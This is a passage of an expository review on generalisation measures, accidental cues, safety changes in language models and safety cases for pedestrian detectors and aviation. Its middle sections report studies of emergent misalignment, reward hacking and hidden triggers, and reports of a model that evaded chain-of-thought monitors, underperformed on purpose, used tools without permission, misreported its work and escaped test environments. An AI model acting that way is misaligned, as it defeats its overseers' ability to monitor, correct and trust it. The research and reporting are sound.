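They used Kendall's rank correlation, the share of model pairs that a measure ranks correctly minus the share that it ranks wrongly:

| Measure | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best version of sharpness | 0.484 | 74% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 56% |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | 23% |

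The path norm combines the strengths of all the routes from input to output. The spectral bound was usually higher for networks that generalised well, although theory had suggested it would be lower.

A positive correlation may only reflect a network's depth. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that captured only depth, and was random otherwise, would have a correlation of 0.362, almost as high as the path norm's. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one of seven training or design choices, and averaged the results over all seven. The depth-only measure's correlation then dropped to 0.11, while the path norm's was 0.311 and the best sharpness measure's was 0.516, so sharpness predicted something beyond depth.

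Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging measures by their average performance. A measure that ranks networks correctly when the learning rate changes but wrongly when the width changes can have a good average and still mislead someone choosing a width. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and judged each measure by its worst setting. Every measure had at least one setting in which it was always wrong. Most could predict the effect of more training data, but none reliably predicted the effects of width and depth.

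Flatness did worse still on larger, more modern networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, examined several existing collections of models:

- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with error rates from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative.
- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures, flatter models consistently made more errors on shifted images such as sketches. A higher learning rate during fine-tuning probably explains this, since it gave flatter models but also changed more of the robust features that CLIP had learned beforehand.
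- Among 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. Yet their error rates on one set of sentences designed to defeat shortcuts ranged from 45% to 95%.

They also trained conventional networks on CIFAR-10, as the earlier studies had. Sharpness predicted error well among networks trained with the same image alterations. Across all the networks, its correlation with error was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. So sharpness can help compare closely related models in some settings, but a developer can't know which settings without measuring the errors anyway.

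Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, showed that some measures depend strongly on incidental details. When they switched a network from one standard version of gradient descent to another, its test error barely changed, but with small training sets its path norm fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1. A different learning rate brought it back to 100,000 or more. Another well-regarded measure, from the PAC-Bayes family, was more stable but gave nearly the same values for easy and difficult datasets.

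One measure estimates how likely a network with random parameters is to fit the training set. It tracked difficulty and the effect of more data. But it doesn't depend on the parameters that training produced, so it can't explain why two of D'Amour and colleagues' retina models behave differently.

### Does changing the property change the errors?

A correlation across models does not show that making a network flatter or less sensitive would make it fail less. Zhang and Louis give a counterexample for measures that depend on the size of the parameters. They proved that, for a common type of network, two training schedules can produce the same predictions at every step while the parameters grow to very different sizes. Such a measure can therefore rise by orders of magnitude without any change in the network's answers.

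The evidence for flatness is better but indirect. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low even after the worst small change to its parameters, and Zhang and Louis note that it typically improves accuracy. The improvement could plausibly have a cause other than flatness, because the correlations in larger networks are weak and, as Jiang and colleagues warn, adding a measure to the training objective can affect training in other ways.

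The correlational and experimental evidence on sensitivity conflict. The spectral bound was higher for networks that generalised better, but Zhang and Louis cite studies in which limiting sensitivity during training often improved accuracy on new data. Much of the negative correlation between the bound and the errors may come from choices such as depth and dropout, which affect both. Adversarial training also reduces sensitivity, but it usually lowered accuracy in the experiments described earlier.

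### Coverage and distance

Properties of the training data are easier to connect to particular hazards. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), by engineers at Bosch, lists insufficient coverage of the conditions in which a car is meant to operate as one concern. A simple measure of coverage is the fraction of possible combinations of conditions that appear in the dataset. Ten attributes, such as weather and road type, with five values each give almost 10 million combinations, so no dataset of real drives will contain them all.

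Rare cases can also be missing by chance. If a dangerous event occurs in one scene in 100,000, a dataset of 100,000 independent scenes has a 37% chance of containing none. A coverage score that counts every combination of attributes equally ignores severity, and it includes only the attributes somebody listed. When electric scooters appeared, many detection datasets had no examples of them, and a detector would generally have classified their riders as pedestrians. The Bosch list comes from expert discussions, so it identifies plausible causes of failure but doesn't measure how well coverage predicts failure.

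Another approach measures the distance between the training and test data. White, Hond and Asgari (2020), in *Quantifying Dataset Properties for Systematic Artificial Neural Network Classifier Verification*, propose such a measure and suggest that a safety requirement could state how performance may vary with distance. For instance, a system might need 99% accuracy up to a distance of 0.2 and 95% up to 0.5. This would at least stop a developer from presenting a test on near-copies of the training images as evidence of how the model performs in new conditions.

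Distance alone is a weak predictor, however. Classical theory gives guarantees of the form

$$|\text{familiar accuracy} - \text{shifted accuracy}| \le \text{distance}$$

If the distance is 0.3, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data could have anywhere from 65% to 100% accuracy after the shift. Distance between datasets also can't explain why models tested on the same data perform differently. All the tissue classifiers were tested on data from the same new hospital, and some were almost perfectly accurate while others performed at about chance.

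### Accidental cues

An accidental cue, like the snow behind the bears, accompanies the correct label in the training data but not when the model is used. D'Amour and colleagues describe a case, reported by Winkler and colleagues in 2019, in which a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous. A system meant to help with diagnosis would see the skin before anyone had marked it.

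Suppose ink surrounds 80% of the cancers and 10% of the harmless moles in a dataset with equal numbers of each. A model that relied only on ink would classify 85% of that dataset correctly but would miss every cancer on unmarked skin.

Lowering the loss makes the model rely more on the doctors' ink marks, because the marks contain information that the image of the lesion may lack, so the best possible model on that data uses them. In other cases, including many of D'Amour and colleagues' language models, solutions with and without the cue fit the training data equally well, and the seed influences which one the network finds. Testing several seeds could reveal a better model in those cases, but the ink problem requires different data.

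Developers can check for a cue by hiding the information the model is supposed to use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) did this for sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI. A classifier trained on both sentences was right 89.4% of the time, and one trained on only the second sentence was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This shows that the dataset contains usable cues, but not how much the full classifier depends on them.

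Changing the cue in the test data gives more direct evidence. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested sound classifiers that learn a new class from one or five recordings. Accuracy fell when the background noise no longer matched the class, and fell further when the noise more often matched recordings of a different class.

Developers can test whether changing the training data reduces a model's dependence on accidental cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about pictures, varying the proportion of training examples in which an accidental cue misleads models. As the proportion rose, both models became more accurate on new examples of this kind but less accurate on ordinary ones. This experiment is better evidence of cause than any of the correlations with flatness or margin.

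Training settings such as the learning rate may matter too. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates reduce reliance on accidental cues, but the CLIP models fine-tuned with higher learning rates did worse on shifted images. A high rate may help a network learning from scratch but harm one that already has good features.

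All these checks require someone to suspect the cue first. To find unsuspected cues, the National Academies suggest using explanation methods as "data debuggers". These methods highlight the parts of an image or the training examples that influenced an answer. The National Academies add that this takes a lot of human labour, and that methods for learning only causal relationships often need controlled experiments, which may be hard to carry out in a safety-critical setting.

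## How training choices change the safety of language models

Image classifiers that do better on data resembling their training data usually do better on data that differs from it too. If language models also became safer as they became more capable, developers could improve both safety and capability by training larger models on more text. Researchers have tested this idea by comparing the scores of existing models. They have also run experiments that change only one part of training, which give better evidence about causes.

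### Capability and safety scores

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared 26 chat models, including a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion. They measured capability with 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models, known as the first principal component. This capability score captured 71% of the variation in all 12. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means safer:

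| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
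| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are hardly distinct from tests of general capability, given that pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68. A developer could raise all three scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety.

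The more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they behaved worse in the games and agreed with users more readily. The jailbreak results are too uncertain to show a trend, because with 26 models a correlation of −0.28 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.1. The strong result for biology is almost true by definition, since a model that knows more about everything also knows more about dangerous subjects.

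The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.09 and 0.24, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

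A benchmark with a high correlation is still useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the reason. But the benchmark can't show whether a safety method achieved anything beyond a general improvement. The models date from 2024 or earlier and came from companies with different data and safety training, so these correlations don't show what would happen if one developer changed only a model's size.

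### Why a rising reward can hide falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when preference training pushes a language model too hard towards high scores from its reward model. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of an answer. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

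The team then optimised a language model against one of the small reward models and used the gold score to check the results. One method was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of drift from the starting model, the gold score followed

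$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\quad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly further optimisation counts against it. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

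| Answers to choose from | Drift $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In the experiments, the small reward model's score kept rising after the quality of the answers peaked. A developer who watched only that score would have thought the answers were still improving when they were getting worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

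Noise in the reward model explains part of the gap between its score and true quality. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an unrelated error that varies just as much. Selecting high scores then favors quality and score-raising errors equally, so only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality would still rise with the score, so Gao and colleagues concluded that this simple kind of noise could not explain why quality falls. Distribution shift is a likely cause, because the language model starts to write answers unlike any in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

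Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The usual penalty for drift made training settle earlier but did not raise quality at any given amount of drift, so it worked like stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

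*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in preference training without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so developers can't use their formulas to calculate how many comparisons are enough. Both experiments used a language model in place of human judgment, so the curves show declining agreement with that model, not harm to anyone. The problem should still arise with any learned score, including one for safety.

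### Insecure code and misbehaviour elsewhere

A little extra training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this discovery, which Betley and another team published in 2025. That team fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for and was not warned about. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The team called this emergent misalignment.

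The team also trained one set of control models on secure answers to the same requests. A second set was trained on the same insecure answers, but with requests that explicitly asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither set became broadly misaligned. Since the insecure answers were identical, the flaws alone can't explain the misalignment, and the context that made them look malicious or innocent must have mattered.

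Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they trained models on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Only the wrong answers caused broad misalignment. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to find in a training set.

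The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model received only a reward for wrong answers and no examples to copy. This suggests that training activated something the model had already learned, because a reward is a single number per answer and contains very little information about how to be malicious.

### Explanations for the spread

In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, including villains and internet trolls. A person who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious in other ways too. When a model is then trained on insecure code, becoming more like such a person may be an easy way to fit the examples, and the model would pick up the person's other habits as well. This would explain why training on the same code did little damage when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code.

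Experiments on models' internal activity support this account. Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million directions in GPT-4o's activity and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one corresponded to a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with four open models and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. They also found stories about villains and domination among the pretraining documents linked to the directions.

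*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of persona directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model with no harmful fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

The persona account may still be incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to portray characters consistently. Its evidence is that repeated answers to the same question under the same persona became less stable. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes emergent misalignment to the erosion of earlier safety training. Fine-tuning does cause such erosion, and even harmless data can weaken refusals, as it did in the models that Maini and colleagues fine-tuned on school mathematics. But erosion can't be the whole explanation,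 because Wang and colleagues found just as much emergent misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Wang and colleagues reported an encouraging result about repair, in which further training on only 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that harmless data makes models look safe on the usual test questions. They then asked the same questions with a reminder of the original training, an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. These are the rates of misaligned answers after training on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations:

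| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, usual questions | GPT-4o, with coding format | GPT-4.1, usual questions | GPT-4.1, with coding format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

When 5% of the training data was insecure code, the model still gave some misaligned answers when the coding format was used. Triggers can also be unrelated to code. After training on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

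Harmless training worked much better when it came after the insecure code instead of being mixed in with it. After 10,000 examples, the rate of bad answers with the coding format was only 0.41%. That is a large improvement, but it is still about ten times the rate without that format, and it would mean many bad answers in a system with millions of users.

Dubiński and colleagues also found a weakness in the original control experiment. GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code for legitimate purposes gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test question mentioned preparing material for a class, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o, which Betley's team had used. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero, so the insecure code had some effect.

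All these experiments deliberately train models on bad data and then test them with short questions, usually with another language model judging the answers. They show that training can cause broad misbehaviour, but not how often ordinary training causes it.

### Learning to cheat on programming tasks

Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, is a more realistic source of bad training examples. For instance, a model might make a program pass its tests without making it work properly. If training rewards this, the model learns to cheat.

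In a 2025 study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that learning to cheat on programming tasks could lead language models to misbehave in other ways. They used the company's production reinforcement learning, so the result is more relevant to commercial models than results from fine-tuning on bad answers. Dubiński and colleagues report that some of the misalignment remained after ordinary preference training, but only in certain contexts.

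MacDiarmid and colleagues substantially reduced the spread through inoculation prompting, which means changing the training prompt to say that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still learn to cheat, but a well-behaved assistant might also cheat when given permission, so training is less likely to change the model's general character. The same logic applies to the control experiment where users asked for insecure code.

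OpenAI's results were only partly similar. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to reward hack on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. The difference may come from the models, the tasks or the definition of misalignment, and no experiment has yet varied these one at a time.

Inoculation can also leave hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called it a malicious assistant. The model then seemed safe with no prompt, but even a harmless one, such as an instruction to be truth-seeking, made misaligned answers reappear. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When they tested it on other questions with the inoculation prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if a different model had written the wrong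 answers used in training, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misaligned answers. The hidden triggers may be weaker in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which probably has both advantages because the model learns from its own attempts and reasons before answering.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed accounts of how safety had changed between its models. The company was reporting on its own products, and because successive models differ in many ways at once, the accounts can't show which training choice caused which change.

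GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also described it as better aligned, partly because of changes to the pretraining data and to grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

However, Astra was harder to monitor. Developers look for signs of bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes completed acts of sabotage undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI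 describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

OpenAI notes that the evidence comes mostly from tests that instructed the model to hide, so it shows that the model can hide but not that it tends to. Still, the two findings are hard to separate, because if the flags in the simulation depended on what Astra wrote in its reasoning, a model that writes down less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

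Nobody has shown publicly what caused the decrease. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token, so more of the computation leaves no written trace. The experts it interviewed mainly worried that other companies would take the technique further, and did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at completing complex tasks and gave up less often, but was less reliable at staying within users' limits. It sometimes used outside tools without permission, even when that could be unsafe, and was less accurate in reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance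 persistence with staying within limits.

This one case fits the pattern of some kinds of safety declining as capability rises, but the press reports give no failure rates. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to look for the root cause and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Over-optimisation is a risk there too, because a model rewarded for reports that look honest to a grader may learn to satisfy the grader instead of reporting honestly.

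### Test scores and harm in use

Alignment tests can stop a release, as they did when GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, but they also miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that no existing pre-release test had covered, so OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests.

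Some of the known harm from language models happened before release. Engadget lists break-ins by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, Australia's public health insurance system and a German programming forum, and links such incidents to models that escaped their isolated test environments. A language model with internet access can harm outsiders while it is still being trained or tested, unlike a driving network in a simulator, which can't injure anyone. This list doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs caused no harm.

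OpenAI has begun to ask for evidence of safety before training continues. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In late September it proposed building towards safety cases for this stage of training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

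The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's proposal for alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would remove tasks that reward cheating and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and block further progress if the rate exceeded set limits. As in deliberative alignment, automated graders would not see the model's reasoning. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation would be hard. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

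Another proposal would make a form of training loss part of safety policy. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes set capability limits. OpenAI would base these limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average next-token loss in bits, so a loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8.

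Under this scheme, a lower loss would call for more caution, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable through reinforcement learning without reaching a limit based on perplexity alone.

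## What a training record can prove in a safety case

OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training runs. The method comes from older industries, and regulators already require it for some nuclear plants, medical devices and air-traffic systems. A developer makes a claim, such as "this detector is safe enough for this car on these roads", breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. An assessor then looks for gaps, and any permission granted covers only the use described.

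Aviation manufacturers usually win approval by showing that they followed a standard the regulator accepts, such as DO-178C for aircraft software. But DO-178C relies on engineers being able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and a trained network has no line of code for recognising a pedestrian. The manufacturer therefore has to offer other evidence, and the training record is an obvious candidate.

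### AMLAS for one pedestrian detector

The best-known method for building such a case comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Several of their examples concern a detector for pedestrians at crossings:

1. Engineers state what the component must do in the car. At 50 metres from the crossing, it must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct positions. If a radar provides a second check, the requirement can be less strict.
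2. They translate this into numbers that a test can measure. The detector must place a person within 5 pixels of the true position and identify anyone present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in all expected lighting and whatever the person's pose.
3. They specify the data. The camera must sit where it will sit on the real car, the images must cover sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lamps, and annotators must mark the edge of each pedestrian nearest the road. A separate team collects verification images meant to break the model and hides them from the developers.
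4. The developers train candidate models, test them on internal data and keep a log of every important decision.
5. Independent testers run the chosen model on the hidden images, and may also try to prove some of its properties mathematically.
6. Engineers install the model in the car, test the whole system and monitor it in use. If the developers assumed daylight, for example, the car must measure the light and hand over to a human driver when it gets too dark.

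The training objective belongs in the fourth stage. The developers might record in the log that they penalised large networks, stopped training once the loss had settled, or chose a threshold to limit false alarms. If they used a harm-weighted loss or group DRO, they would record that too, with their reasons for choosing it. In the safety argument, the log supports the claim that the development approach was appropriate. The claim that the detector meets its requirements rests on the test results, and the log only adds confidence in them.

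The translation in the second stage is often the weakest step. If 5% of frames contain a person, a detector that never reports anyone is 95% accurate and would meet a 93% accuracy requirement. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, face a similar difficulty with stop signs. They first require the detector to find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They then replace these three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and the developer has to justify that meeting it guarantees the original three. In Liao and colleagues' simulations, mean average precision was the weakest of the four predictors of collisions.

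Even the original limits depend on the rest of the car. At 30 frames per second, a false-detection rate of 1% allows 18 false stop signs a minute, so the software that combines frames must remove nearly all of them. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector that is right in 80% of frames and a system that takes a majority vote across frames. With five frames and independent errors, the vote would be right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the detector misses the same person in all five frames because of a dark coat.

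### How much failure-free testing is enough

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial. The chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The death rate on United States roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Driving that far would take a hundred cars more than twelve years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour. If one person died along the way, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

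For aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, the same formula gives three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

The trials also have to be independent, and frames from the same video are not. If a pedestrian detector makes no errors on 10,000 frames, treating each frame as a trial gives an upper limit of 0.03% on its error rate. At 30 frames per second, those frames are less than six minutes of video, which might show 20 pedestrians. Treating each pedestrian as a trial raises the upper limit to about 14%.

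A retrained model is a different product, so strictly its count of miles starts again from zero. To count the old model's miles as well, a developer has to argue that the change was small, which requires a record of what changed in the data, the loss and the settings.

### Why bounds from training data are too loose

Generalisation bounds, such as Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem, use the error rate on the training images to calculate an upper limit on the error rate in use. A simpler bound shows why they give no useful limit for large networks.

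For one fixed model and $n$ independent images, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Training, however, picks a model because it did well on those images. If the model takes $b$ bits to store, there were up to $2^b$ models to pick from, and any of them might have looked good by luck. Adding up their chances and setting the total to 5% gives

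$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b\,\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

| | Images | Margin above the measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model, new test images | 10,000 | 1.2 points |
| Best of 100 models, same test images | 10,000 | 1.9 points |
| Network stored in 100,000 bits, training images | 1 million | 19 points |
| Network with 1 million 32-bit parameters, training images | 1 million | 333 points |

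The last row provides no evidence because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. A million parameters is also small for a modern network. Reducing the margin in that row to one percentage point would take about 110 billion training images. Tighter bounds exist for networks that compress well or lie in flat regions of the loss, but supporting a failure rate of one in a million would require a margin below 0.0001 percentage points. None of these bounds covers distribution shift.

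Ordinary testing on new images is far more informative, provided that the developers have not used those images to make decisions. A training record can show that the test images stayed out of training and how many candidates the team tried on them. With 100 candidates, the margin rises from 1.2 to 1.9 points. Without the record, an assessor can't tell which margin applies.

### Learning assurance in aviation

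In 2019, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began studying how far neural networks generalise, in a joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on machine learning. Aviation engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. The project produced a "W-shaped" process that adds steps for data and training in the middle. A second project looked at how to keep a model's guarantees when it moves to the aircraft's own hardware. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second project and summarises the first. Cima and colleagues also caution that trying several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantees unless the team controls it carefully.

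EASA calls the resulting approach learning assurance. The applicant must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and generalises well enough. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the main objectives in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Applicants must document how they produced each version of a model, from raw data to the final training run, and one objective, LM-04, requires quantifiable generalisation bounds. None of the objectives they describe requires a particular loss function.

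Given the numbers above, LM-04 is hard to meet by theory alone. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theoretical analysis with extensive tests on varied data. EASA funded the MLEAP research project partly to find practical methods. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that some of EASA's objectives can only be verified empirically and others can't be verified at all.

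Aviation grades components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level D, where it would be minor, and level E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will therefore at first exclude machine learning from levels A and B and accept only supervised learning that ends before the aircraft enters service. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a proposed third issue of its guidance, which also covers reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

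SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, are writing the international standard together as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D.

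In the meantime, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence needed for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and pilots can ignore the advice.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and Burton's causal model

In December 2024, ISO released ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, as a "publicly available specification", which is not yet a full international standard. It covers safety requirements, data, development, testing and monitoring in use, and the argument that connects them. An older standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, and it requires numerical criteria for acceptable safety.

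*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains how the different kinds of evidence could be combined into such a criterion. In the paper's causal model, a harmful failure results from a chain of events. A problem in development, such as a shortage of night images, leaves the trained model with a weakness. An input in use, perhaps a pedestrian in a dark coat, then triggers an error. If no later check catches the error, the car acts unsafely.

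He sorts the evidence by the part of the chain it concerns:

- direct measurements of how often the whole machine-learning system fails
- tests of particular weaknesses, such as long runs of missed detections or sensitivity to noise
- measurements of how many errors the checks catch in operation
- design measures, including the choice of data and training method

Burton lists adversarial training as the design measure for pedestrians missed because of small changes to the image, resistance to such changes as the metric, and robustness certificates as the check during operation. Training is meant to remove a cause of failure, and the other evidence has to show whether it did.

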